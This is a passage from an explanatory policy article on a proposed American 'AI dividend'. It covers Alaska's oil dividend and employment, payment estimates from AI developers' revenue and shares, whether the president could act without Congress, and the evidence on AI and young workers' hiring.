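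A payout rule would probably not settle this argument in Washington either. It can keep the government from spending the fund too fast, but a legislature that controls the payout can still cut people's share.

### Does the dividend stop people working?

Because nearly every Alaskan gets the dividend, researchers can't compare residents who receive it with similar residents who don't. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Jones and Marinescu (2022) instead built a "synthetic Alaska", a weighted mix of other states matched to Alaska on employment, age, education and industry from 1977 to 1981, before the payments began. When they studied employment, the mix included Utah, Wyoming and Washington. They then compared the mix with Alaska from 1982 to 2014.

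The share of people aged 16 and over with a job was 0.1 percentage points higher in Alaska than in its synthetic twin, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.0 points lower to 3.3 points higher. To check whether the gap could be due to chance, the economists repeated the comparison 1,836 times, as if a dividend had started in other states or other years. About 94% of these comparisons produced a larger gap.

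Part-time work did rise by 1.8 percentage points, or 17% (interval 0.4 to 3.2 points). The increase was largest among married women. Some people may have cut their hours because they had extra money, and others who would otherwise have had no job may have taken a part-time one.

Jones and Marinescu suggest that two effects cancelled out. Earlier research implied that the extra income would reduce employment by about 1.7 points, while spending it in local businesses would raise employment by about 1.0 point. The study is good evidence against a collapse in employment, but it can't rule out a modest loss, because a 1.7-point fall is well inside its confidence interval. It also provides little evidence about payments large enough to live on, since the average family received about $3,900 a year.

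### From oil to AI

Alaska collects oil royalties because it owns land with oil under it. The federal government doesn't own OpenAI's models, so it has no comparable royalties to collect. An AI company could also move some of its business to another country, which an oil company can't do with an oilfield.

Alaska received its oil royalties as cash, which it could invest in many industries. By 2016 the state's annual oil revenue equaled only 0.6% of the fund's value, so a bad year for oil did little damage to the fund. A national fund that received AI shares would have to sell many of them before it could diversify in the same way, and selling $1 trillion worth might push down their price.

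Alaska's fund is also large relative to the state's population, with at least $130,000 for each dividend recipient. A national fund with the same amount for each of 340 million Americans would need about $44 trillion. Even Sanders's office expects only $7 trillion from taking half of the industry.

Alaska's employment result may not carry over either. Its fund earns money from investments around the world, so the dividend brings new spending into local shops. A national AI dividend would come largely from American shareholders and customers, who would have less to spend. Poorer households tend to spend more of any extra money than wealthy shareholders do, so the dividend might still raise employment, but probably by less than in Alaska.

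## How much might each American receive?

The administration has not said how much an AI dividend would pay, so any estimate depends on assumed percentages. The estimates below assume that about 340 million people receive equal payments, that there are no administrative costs, and that companies' sales and share prices stay the same after they start paying. If only adults qualified, each payment would be about a quarter larger.

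### A share of revenue

OpenAI's annualised revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). A 5% share of that is $2.5 billion, or about $7 a year for each American.

Anthropic is now the larger of the two, with annualised revenue that reached about $81 billion on 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The figure for Elon Musk's xAI is older and much smaller.

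| Developer | Latest revenue figure | 5% of it | Per American, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $50 billion (annualised, November 2026) | $2.5 billion | $7.35 |
| Anthropic | $81 billion (annualised, October 2026) | $4.05 billion | $11.91 |
| xAI | $3.2 billion (2025) | $160 million | $0.47 |
| Total | $134 billion | $6.7 billion | About $20 |

A family of four would get about $80 a year. The 3% share Amodei suggested would give each person $12. A 15% share, the rate Nvidia accepted on its chip sales to China in 2025, would give each person $59. Including Google, Microsoft and Amazon would raise these amounts, but how much depends on how the government defines AI revenue.

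The first year's payment would probably be smaller than the table suggests, because annualised revenue is an estimate based on recent sales rather than money already received. Anthropic takes its usage charges from the past 28 days and its subscription charges from one month, then scales both up to a year. It recorded $33.2 billion in revenue from January to September, 5% of which is about $5 per American. OpenAI wouldn't tell Forlini how it calculates its figure. In October, AI shares fell after a report that OpenAI's figure was much lower than investors had believed (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*).

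Some Americans would also pay part of the cost. If developers passed the whole 5% on to customers, someone who spends $240 a year on a chatbot would pay about $13 more and get $20 back. A small business that spends $10,000 a year on AI models would pay over $500 more, and its owner would get the same $20.

### A share of the companies

A 5% stake in a company worth $1 trillion is worth $50 billion. If a fund held that stake and paid out 5% of its value each year, it would distribute $2.5 billion, or about $7 per American. With a 50% stake, the annual payment would be about $74 each.

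The three best-known American developers are now worth more than that on average. Anthropic went public at $83 a share, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). By 4 December its shares had risen 45%, making the company worth roughly $2.2 trillion. SpaceX, which owns xAI, was worth about $1.95 trillion in November, though much of that value comes from rockets and satellites.

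OpenAI's value is less certain because its shares don't trade on an exchange. It has been trying to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a target it had already reduced, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). At its summer valuation of $852 billion, the 5% stake OpenAI reportedly discussed would have paid each American about $6 a year.

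The next table shows what each American would receive per year if a fund paid out 5% of its value annually. It covers the 1–5% stakes that industry supporters had in mind in June and the 50% stake that Sanders wants.

| Company | Assumed value | 1% stake | 5% stake | 50% stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $2.2 trillion | $3 | $16 | $162 |
| SpaceX | $1.95 trillion | $3 | $14 | $143 |
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | $2 | $9 | $92 |
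| Total (before rounding) | $5.4 trillion | $8 | $40 | $397 |

The voluntary stakes would pay each American between $8 and $40 a year. Selling all three 5% stakes at these prices would instead give each person a single payment of about $794.

These amounts could change quickly. On 19 November, Anthropic's first day of trading, its shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. A 5% stake in Anthropic would have supported a yearly payment of $11 if the fund had valued it at the offer price, $15 at the opening price, $13 at the closing price or $16 at the 4 December price.

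Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to donate 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). That is more than a 5% government stake in the company would be worth. Divided equally among Americans, the donation would be a one-time payment of about $329 each. But the pledge is to charity, and charities may spend much of the money on people in other countries.

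### What it would take to pay $1,000

Paying every American $1,000 a year would cost $340 billion. To cover that with 5% of their revenue, AI companies would need to bring in $6.8 trillion a year, about 51 times the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Even if the government took all the revenue of those three companies, each American would get $395.

Revenue would reach $6.8 trillion in just under six years if it doubled every year, in almost ten years if it grew 50% a year, and in more than twenty years if it grew 20% a year.

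Anthropic has been growing much faster than any of those rates. Its revenue rose 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third, to $17 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). If it kept growing by 47% every quarter, Anthropic alone would reach $6.8 trillion a year in about three years. But that would make one company's sales about a fifth the size of the American economy, and its growth has already slowed. Anthropic cautions that its annualised revenue is not a forecast. It also warns in its filing for investors that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*).

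Price competition could also hold revenue down. Anthropic estimated that lower prices and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Lower prices help the people and businesses that use AI, but they also shrink the dividend unless customers buy enough more to offset the price cuts.

OpenAI has struggled to predict its sales even a few months ahead. Forlini reported that its annualised revenue in November was about 20% below the company's internal forecast, which implies a forecast of around $62 billion. Meeting that forecast would have raised the 5% payment from about $7 to $9. Revenue had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters, then stayed roughly flat for two months, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

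Anthropic's spending plans give a rough idea of how much more it expects to earn. It has committed to spend $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, nearly all of it on computing. That averages about $106 billion a year. Investors might cover part of this, but the company would need much higher sales to afford it for long. If its revenue reached $200 billion a year, 5% of that revenue would pay each American $29.

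Paying $1,000 from shares would be just as hard. A fund that pays out 5% of its value a year would need $6.8 trillion in shares. If it owned 5% of each company, those companies would have to be worth $136 trillion in total, about 27 times Apple's value of $5.1 trillion in November.

With 50% stakes, the companies would need a combined value of $13.6 trillion. Sanders's office assumed a similar value when it estimated that his fund would hold $7 trillion. Adding Nvidia, worth $3.6 trillion in November, to the three developers brings the total to $9 trillion, and half of that would support payments of about $660 each. Even this is probably too high for those four companies, because Sanders's bill would take half of SpaceX's AI business but none of its rocket business. The rest of the $7 trillion would have to come mainly from the AI businesses of companies like Google, Microsoft and Amazon,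 and those businesses have no market price of their own.

### What losses do to the payment

OpenAI's sales fell $13.5 billion short of the cost of running its business last quarter, according to Landymore. That operating loss is almost as large as the loss projected for all of 2026 in older internal company documents cited by Lichtenberg.

OpenAI could still afford a 5% charge on its revenue for now. It expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year, and a person familiar with its finances told Fortune that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. At that rate the money would last almost three years. The charge would take $2.5 billion a year, enough for a dividend of $7 a person, and would shorten that time by less than two months.

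Anthropic is much closer to breaking even, so the charge would affect its results more. A 5% share of its third-quarter revenue would have been about $850 million, which would have increased its operating loss for the quarter from $567 million to about $1.4 billion.

A tax on profit would have raised almost nothing from either company. In the second quarter, Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million, and a 5% tax on that would have given each American 14 cents. In the third quarter, the same tax would have raised nothing, even though Anthropic's sales were much higher.

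The amount also depends on which costs are deducted from revenue. Anthropic's third-quarter loss included $2 billion in charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. Excluding those charges and the cost of paying staff in shares, the company made a profit of 15% of revenue, or about $2.6 billion. A 5% tax on that profit would have raised 38 cents for each American.

By a broader measure, net loss, Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of the year, but $94 billion of that came from an accounting adjustment, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Nolan linked most of the third-quarter net loss to the rising value of the company's convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and the company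 had to record the increase as a loss, even though it didn't have to pay anyone that money. The loss was partly a sign that investors thought the company was doing well.

### Selling shares to pay citizens

A company's losses affect a fund that owns its shares mainly through the share price. Anthropic's investors made money in the weeks after its stock market listing even though the company had just reported an operating loss. But Anthropic is unlikely to pay a dividend soon, because it has about $70.7 billion in commitments, mostly for computing, due in the year from 30 September.

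Without dividends or other income, a fund with 5% of Anthropic would have to sell a twentieth of its shares, worth $5.5 billion, to make its first payment of $16 to each American. If it sold a twentieth of its remaining shares every year, it would have about 60% of its original shares left after ten years, or 3% of the company.

If the share price stayed flat, the $16 payment would fall to about $10 after those ten years of sales. The price would have to rise by about 5.3% a year to keep the payment at $16, and faster to keep up with inflation. Either way, the government would own a smaller percentage of the company and receive a smaller share of any large dividends Anthropic might pay in the 2040s.

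Some of the shares would be easy to sell. Anthropic joined the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Investors bought $81 billion of its shares in the initial offering, so they could probably buy another $5.5 billion over a year. SpaceX has been listed since June.

OpenAI has filed confidentially to go public. It will probably start trading in 2027, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. Until then, a fund that wanted to sell OpenAI shares would have to find private buyers and might need the company's approval.

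A fund that owned 5% of OpenAI would need to sell about $3.1 billion of shares a year to pay each American $9. This would be a bad time to look for buyers, because OpenAI has had trouble completing a $20 billion funding round, even after reducing its target valuation and the amount it wanted to raise. The fund would be competing with OpenAI for the same investors, and it might have to accept a low price if it had promised the payment by a certain date.

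## Can the president do this without Congress?

The president almost certainly can't do this without Congress if the plan is for the government to collect money from AI companies and send it to every American. He would need legal authority both to collect the money and to pay it out. He might be able to collect it from a company that is willing to pay. Paying it out is harder, because even lawfully collected money stays in the Treasury until Congress passes a law to spend it.

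### Taxes, fees and gifts

Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power to "lay and collect Taxes". A company owes a tax whether or not it gets anything in return, whereas a fee pays for a service the payer receives. A gift is a payment the giver was free not to make.

Courts look at how a payment works as well as what the government calls it. If a federal agency spent $60,000 testing a new model from Tern, the small bookkeeping company, it could probably bill Tern for that amount under a 1952 law that lets agencies charge for services. If the agency charged 5% of revenue instead, Tern would owe $500,000 and Anthropic about $4 billion for the same tests. That charge looks like a tax, which an agency can't create.

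Trump has already lost a case about the taxing power. In 2025 he put tariffs on imports from nearly every country under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law on foreign threats that lets a president "regulate" imports. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that the power to regulate imports does not include the power to tax them. The government conceded that the president has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime, and it couldn't identify any other law in which "regulate" included taxation.

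Three of the six also said that a president needs clear permission from Congress for something of such economic importance. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the law was enough to decide the case, so the broader reasoning is not binding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026), a briefing from Congress's non-partisan research arm. The binding part of the ruling would probably still defeat an executive order that made AI companies hand over 5% of their revenue. Export-control law, for example, lets the president restrict sales of AI models abroad, but not tax their developers.

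The ruling left the president free to use laws that do mention duties. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act lets him put tariffs on imports that threaten national security. He could try to use it to raise money from imported chips, but not from chatbot subscriptions that American companies sell within the United States.

An unlawful levy can also leave the government owing large refunds. By September the Treasury was paying out more in tariff refunds than it was collecting in tariffs, according to ABC News' *Reality check -- you probably won't get a $5,000 Trump check* (2026). If it had already sent the tariff money to households, it would have had to pay the refunds from other funds.

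### Shares and cash that companies agree to give

If a company gives willingly, the government doesn't need a tax, but officials still need legal permission to accept the gift and keep it. One law lets the Treasury accept gifts, including shares, to reduce the national debt, but it must sell the shares and put the proceeds towards the debt. The Commerce Department can accept gifts that help with its own work, but sending cheques to 340 million people would be hard to describe as that work. Neither law clearly lets a department hold 5% of OpenAI on the public's behalf.

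Fortune (2026) reported in June that the administration would probably need authorisation from Congress to hold donated shares, or would have to put them in a government-affiliated body. Creating a new body could also require a law, because an agency can't set up a corporation to act for it without specific authority from Congress.

The administration has taken shares in more than a dozen companies. It used the Defense Production Act and the CHIPS Act, and turned some government loans into shares, according to the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank. Earlier administrations used such laws for grants and loans, and an analysis published by the Council on Foreign Relations called the move to shareholding "potentially illegal". Intel told investors that a court or a later administration could declare its deal with the government "unauthorized, void, or voidable", as the LPE Project,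 a blog on law and political economy, noted. The Defense Department has also bought stakes, and Lawfare noted that the administration had never publicly explained its legal authority for them.

Peter Harrell, a former White House official, takes a more generous view, arguing that the government has "colorable" authority, meaning a plausible legal case, to take stakes far more often than it used to. Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, has introduced a bill that would write the practice into the Defense Production Act, according to Reason's *Trump Keeps Taking Equity Shares of Private Companies* (2026). But even Harrell's argument may not cover a gift from OpenAI. Intel received grants that Congress had approved, so the government could at least say that the shares were a condition of the money, whereas a donation for a public dividend would not be tied to a grant.

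### Payments made under pressure

If officials demand money without legal authority, which lawyers call an illegal exaction, the payer can sue to get it back, even after agreeing to pay. In *Clapp v. United States* (1954), a federal court let shipowners recover money that maritime officials had required for permission to transfer ships to foreign buyers.

Suppose an official tells a company, Tern, that he will approve its export licence if it "donates" $500,000 to a dividend fund. Tern pays because it would lose much more without the licence. It would have a good claim for a refund, especially if he made the offer by email. If Tern's founder had volunteered the money and nobody had mentioned the licence, the company would have almost no claim. Real cases would often fall between these two, because a company with a pending application can see the connection without being told.

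Tern might also decide that a $500,000 refund isn't worth suing the officials who will handle its next application. Its shareholders might object instead, as an Intel shareholder has done.

### The Nvidia arrangement

The Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". This limits Congress as well as the president, so new legislation couldn't make a true export tax constitutional. The Tax Policy Center described the original 2025 deal with Nvidia and AMD as effectively an export tax. In an article for the Cato Institute, the law professor Ilya Somin wrote that the deal was probably unconstitutional, but he doubted that anyone would challenge it soon.

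The 25% tariff on the H200 is formally a tax on imports, but it may still be illegal because the chips come to the United States only for a required security review before they go on to China. A court could decide that the tariff is a tax on exports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

The plan also faces problems under ordinary statutes. Section 232 lets the president "adjust" imports, but this tariff exempts chips for American data centres and most other domestic uses. It may therefore raise money from exports to China without reducing the imports that supposedly threaten national security. The export-control law also forbids any fee "in connection with" a licence application. No court appears to have decided how broadly that ban applies.

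The administration has some reasonable answers. The tariff could apply to a few chips that stay in the country, and a company could avoid it by making its chips in America. Courts have also traditionally given presidents some leeway on tariffs.

A general tax on AI companies would be easier to defend than a charge on exports. The Supreme Court once upheld a tax on the entire net income of a company that mainly exported. A tax on revenue is less certain to survive, because in 1917 the Court struck down a Pennsylvania tax on a merchant's receipts from export sales, under a similar ban that applies to states. Congress could avoid the question by exempting goods sold abroad.

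It is unclear who could sue over the Nvidia arrangement. The chipmakers might not want to win, since the government could respond by refusing the licences. Two Nvidia shareholders sued in Delaware in January 2026, but for company records, not to end the payments. An unlawful arrangement like this could bring in money for years if nobody with the right to sue wanted to stop it.

### Paying the money out

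Under the Constitution's Appropriations Clause, no money can leave the Treasury without an appropriation, a law that allows spending for a stated purpose. The Miscellaneous Receipts Act requires officials who receive money for the government to deposit it in the Treasury as soon as practicable. Without the Act, the Commerce Department could put Nvidia's payments in its own bank account and write cheques from there.

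These rules cover cash from a tax, a fee, a gift or a sale of shares, unless Congress has made an exception. If OpenAI gave the Treasury $2.5 billion and asked it to pay every American $7, the department would have no authority to make the payments.

When reporters asked Bessent in November 2025 about an earlier promise of $2,000 cheques from tariff revenue, he said, "We need legislation for that" (Fortune, 2025). Two months later Trump said of the same cheques, "I believe we can do that without Congress" (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Plans on Sending $2,000 Rebate Checks Without Congress*, 2026).

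### What happened to the earlier "dividends"

Trump has promised Americans several other dividends since returning to office, and they are a useful test of who was right.

| Promise | Amount | Claimed source of the money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "DOGE dividend", early 2025 | $5,000 per household | Savings from cuts to government | No payment |
| Tariff dividend, November 2025 | At least $2,000 per person, except high earners | Tariffs | No payment |
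| "Warrior dividend", December 2025 | $1,776 per eligible service member | Tariffs and economic growth | Paid from a housing appropriation |
| Midterm dividend, September 2026 | $5,000 per adult citizen | Unclear | No payment |

The DOGE dividend was named after the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk led. Its backers wanted to give taxpayers a fifth of the savings, and the proposed $5,000 payment was based on the office saving $2 trillion. But cancelling a contract doesn't give the president cash to hand out. If Congress appropriated money for medical research and an agency doesn't spend it, the agency can't send it to households instead. Taxpayers never received the dividend (Williams, 2026, *What Happened to Trump's $5,000 Checks?*).

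The tariffs raised money, but no appropriation allowed Trump to distribute it. Joseph Rosenberg of the Tax Policy Center told PolitiFact that Congress could have included a tariff dividend in its 2025 budget law but chose not to. Bessent suggested that the "dividend" could be the tax cuts already on the president's agenda. Then the Supreme Court struck down many of the tariffs. Ten months after Trump promised the cheques, they had not appeared, according to ABC News' *Trump promised $2,000 tariff 'dividends,' but they still haven't materialized* (2026).

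The payment to service members is the exception, and Congress had already approved the money. Its 2025 budget law provided $2.9 billion to "supplement the basic allowance for housing" (quoted in The Fiscal Times, *The Truth About Trump's $1,776 'Warrior Dividends'*, 2025). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to pay out $2.6 billion of it as a one-time supplement. About 1.28 million active-duty members and 174,000 reservists qualified, an official told Defense One (2025). The payments were tax-free and went to ranks up to colonel, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Troop Bonus Checks to Be Paid for Under GOP Tax Law*.

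The White House credited tariffs and economic growth for the "Warrior Dividend," but officials acknowledged that the authority to pay it came from military housing funds, according to the Military.com article *Pentagon Uses Military Housing Funds for $1,776 “Warrior Dividend”* (2025). The president had renamed spending that Congress had approved for troops, and he has no comparable appropriation for the whole population. The closest is the government's deposit in some children's Trump Accounts.

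Trump made his latest promise, of $5,000 payments, on 9 September 2026, the same month as the reports about AI revenue. He again said he didn't think he needed Congress. The payments would have cost about $1.3 trillion. The White House suggested that the money could come from companies' commitments to invest in America, but those commitments are not payments to the government. Trump had made the payments conditional on Republicans keeping both the House and the Senate, and they didn't. From January he would need Democratic votes to pass a law authorising any dividend, including one from AI.

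### If companies paid people themselves

The spending rules don't apply to money that never belongs to the government. Elon Musk can give children SpaceX shares without an appropriation, and a developer can send cheques to people who live near its data centre. Community dividends are therefore the version Trump could most easily promote without Congress.

Congress has already allowed private donors to put money into Trump Accounts, so Bessent's option could work without the government owning the shares. Lutnick's fund would probably need one new law to hold the shares and another to pay out the returns.

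But the president can't get around Congress simply by telling companies where to send the money. In 1983 the Comptroller General, who heads the government's audit office, told the futures trading regulator that it couldn't settle a case by having the accused donate to an educational institution. If the White House required Anthropic to pay every household $20 in return for an export licence, a court could similarly treat the money as the government's. It could also ask what law allowed the White House to demand the payment.

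A truly voluntary national payment would also have practical and legal problems. OpenAI doesn't have a list of every American's bank details, and tax privacy law prevents the IRS from simply handing one over. People would probably have no legal right to next year's payment unless the company had signed a binding promise.

### Could Congress force companies to hand over shares?

Congress has the taxing power that the president lacks, but Bernie Sanders's plan to take half of each large AI company would test the limits of that power. *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms*, a Congressional Research Service report to Congress dated 28 August 2026, warned that companies or their shareholders "may challenge [the plan's] constitutionality", but did not say on what grounds.

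The report compares Sanders's bill and the AI companies' own proposals with arrangements the government already has, such as its "golden share" in U.S. Steel. That share, which the government received as a condition of approving Nippon Steel's purchase of the company, gives it rights over major company decisions. The report recommends none of the options. It found that the White House had released no details of its own discussions as of July.

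One likely challenge would rely on the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a federal programme that had required raisin growers to hand over 47% of their crop one year was a taking, and that the government owed the growers compensation. AI companies would argue that taking half of their shares is much the same.

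Sanders's supporters could answer that his bill imposes a tax. The government doesn't compensate people for ordinary taxes, because that would mean giving the money back. A company that issues new shares also keeps all its chips and data centres, although its existing owners lose half of their stake. But there is no close precedent for a federal tax that a company must pay with half of its own stock. Two law professors have proposed a milder tax payable in stock. One of them, Jeremy Bearer-Friend of George Washington University, told Reuters that it would not give the government a controlling stake. A lower rate, with the option of paying in cash, would look more like an ordinary tax.

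Calling it a tax raises another problem. The Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, though the Sixteenth Amendment exempts taxes on income. A levy on shares would be unworkable if it counted as a direct tax, because two states with equal populations would have to contribute the same amount, even if one had OpenAI and Anthropic and the other had no large AI company.

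Supporters would have to argue that the bill taxes running a large AI business, not owning property. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 1911, when it upheld a tax on doing business as a corporation, but that tax took 1% of income. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Court upheld a one-time tax on shareholders of foreign companies and declined to decide whether Congress could tax wealth in the same way.

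If the companies won a Fifth Amendment claim, the government might be able to keep the shares, but the public would have to pay full price for them.

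## What are the arguments for and against?

Supporters of an AI dividend argue that the public helped create AI and may lose jobs because of it. Some also want the government to own shares in AI companies so it can influence them. Opponents think taxes and cheaper services already spread the gains, and they worry about the government making money from companies it regulates. Critics on the left and the right also suspect AI companies of offering a small payment to avoid something worse.

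### Is the public owed a share?

AI developers train their models on huge amounts of text, images and code, and they haven't paid most of the people who made them. A retired plumber who spent ten years answering boiler questions on an internet forum may have helped a chatbot answer them. Bernie Sanders argued in the New York Times that because AI builds on humanity's collective knowledge, the wealth it creates must benefit humanity. *美国版“AI全民红利”？*, a Chinese news report by 鲍 on Trump's plans, quoted the passage.

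If that is the reason for a dividend, it is hard to see why only Americans should get one. A forum in Manila is as useful to an AI developer as one in Ohio, yet Sanders's bill would spend the money in the United States. An equal payment would also give the plumber no more than someone who had never written anything online.

People who can show that a company used their work may have a stronger claim, and some have sued. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle allegations that it had downloaded their work from pirate sites. The plumber's posts are worth too little to sue over, which is a reasonable argument for paying everybody a little instead of trying to work out what each person contributed.

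Critics can answer that learning from what other people have published doesn't normally create a debt. A novelist who learned to write from library books pays tax on her royalties but owes nothing more for what she read. The comparison is imperfect because a developer copies far more text than any novelist could read, and its model can compete with thousands of writers at once. But search engines also make money from other people's pages, and they don't pay the public a dividend.

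Taxpayers have a better claim when the government can say what it gave a company and what it asked for in return, as it can with Intel's grants. It is harder to justify charging AI companies for the decades of publicly funded research behind computers and the internet, because every other industry has used that research too.

Opponents also say that people already benefit from AI by using it. If a tenant uses a free chatbot to write the letter that gets her $900 deposit back, she gains far more than the roughly $20 a year that a 5% share of the main developers' revenue would pay her. Competition between developers adds to the benefit, because when Anthropic cuts its prices, its customers keep the savings.

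But other businesses may not pass their savings from AI on to customers. In early 2026 the French central bank asked some 7,000 companies about AI. Genre and Parpais report that the firms expected larger productivity gains over the next three years but no significant fall in their selling prices. If the firms are right, most of the savings will go to their owners, or to workers who can bargain for higher pay.

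Taxes take part of the gains from AI, though developers that lose money pay little tax on profits. Many Americans also own shares in some AI companies through index funds in their retirement accounts. But the richest tenth of households own most of the country's shares, so rising share prices spread the gains very unevenly.

It is also unclear how much there will be to share. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, a January 2026 paper by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, lists estimates of how much AI could raise economic output, ranging from about 1% to more than 45%. The "divergence" in the title is between countries that lead in AI and those that fall behind, not between rich and poor Americans.

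The Penn Wharton Budget Model, one of the more cautious forecasts, estimates that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% within ten years. In an economy of roughly $32 trillion, that would be $480 billion a year, or about $1,400 per American if divided equally. A 5% share of the revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would raise only $6.7 billion. Most of the gain would go to businesses that use AI, and to their workers, customers and owners, so a charge on developers would capture very little of it. A general tax on profits or high incomes would capture much more, without requiring a definition of an AI company.

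### Do job losses call for a dividend?

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written that if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, many will probably need "long-term income support", as quoted in Moneywise's *'The public will become very rich'*. This argument depends largely on whether that reduction happens, and by June 2026 both Amodei and Sam Altman had withdrawn their earlier predictions of a jobs apocalypse as they prepared to sell shares to the public (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

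Layoff announcements are poor evidence of whether AI is eliminating jobs. Lichtenberg reported that technology companies had already cut more than 142,000 jobs in 2026 by early June, and that several of them cited their investment in AI. But Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, complained that some executives credit AI for cuts they made because a competitor was beating them. Investors would rather hear that a company needs fewer people because of AI than that it is losing customers.

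Payroll records are more useful because they show who has a job, whatever the company says. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for many American employers. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. It ranks occupations by how much of their work a language model could do, divides them into five groups, and compares employment before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022.

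Between 2022 and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. That left young people's employment in the exposed jobs 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The gap was 15% in July 2025.

Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose about 6%. Companies mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The losses were mainly in occupations where people get AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in those where people more often use it to help with their own work.

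The economists don't say that AI caused the gap. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, or account for remote work and higher interest rates. But it shrinks when they account for education, and some differences between exposed and less exposed jobs began before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger at the ADP firms than in national surveys. In a summary of the study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add that estimates accounting for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the method of calculation.

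Still, other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford.

French employers have also been hiring fewer young people for jobs that AI can do. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France, the central bank, examined permanent contracts, which strongly protect French workers against dismissal. The researchers combined official records of hires and departures from January 2019 to March 2026 with a survey of how companies use AI. They had a language model judge which tasks in each occupation AI could perform.

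Permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell 28% in the occupations most exposed to generative AI between November 2022 and March 2026, compared with 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. Translators, journalists and word-processing operators were among the most exposed. Employers in these occupations now hire about 75,000 fewer young people a year.

Departures also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least, so that figure does not mean 75,000 jobs were lost. When fewer people leave, a company can hire less and keep the same number of staff. Bergeaud and colleagues found that total employment at companies that use AI intensively was not significantly different from employment elsewhere. Lower hiring hurts graduates looking for a first job without causing mass unemployment.

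MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reported that a Statistics Canada study, however, found little evidence that AI was to blame for a fall in youth hiring. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reported that hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. AI can't easily explain that part of the fall. The French data show some of the same general weakness, with hiring down 7.5% even in the least exposed occupations.

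The White House economists also described the evidence as mixed and pointed out that unemployment was only 4.4% in December 2025. They suggested that AI could create more work than it destroys, as some earlier technologies did. They said this would happen if AI made workers more productive, companies cut prices as a result, and customers then bought so much more that employers needed extra staff.

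Suppose AI lets a bookkeeper look after 40 clients instead of 20. A town will need fewer bookkeepers unless lower prices at least double the number of clients. Radiologists are an encouraging example, because people once expected AI to replace them but their employment is now historically high. The French survey is less encouraging. Customers have no new reason to buy more if companies don't plan to cut prices, and the surveyed firms expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment.

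The Council of Economic Advisers also said that AI could be an exception to the historical pattern if it became able to work as independently as people do. AI agents have improved a lot since the paper came out in January, so its reassurance is less convincing now.

Even if AI takes many jobs, a small equal payment would hardly help the people who lose them. For someone who earned $40,000 a year, $20 is about an hour's pay. The same $6.7 billion would help these people much more if the government gave it only to them. Divided among a million people, it would come to $6,700 each.

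Somebody would then have to decide whose job AI had taken, which is difficult when a company lays people off for several reasons at once. It is harder still when young people are never hired in the first place, as in the American and French data. A 23-year-old in that position has no former employer to name and usually can't claim unemployment benefits because she hasn't worked for long enough, but an equal payment would at least reach her.

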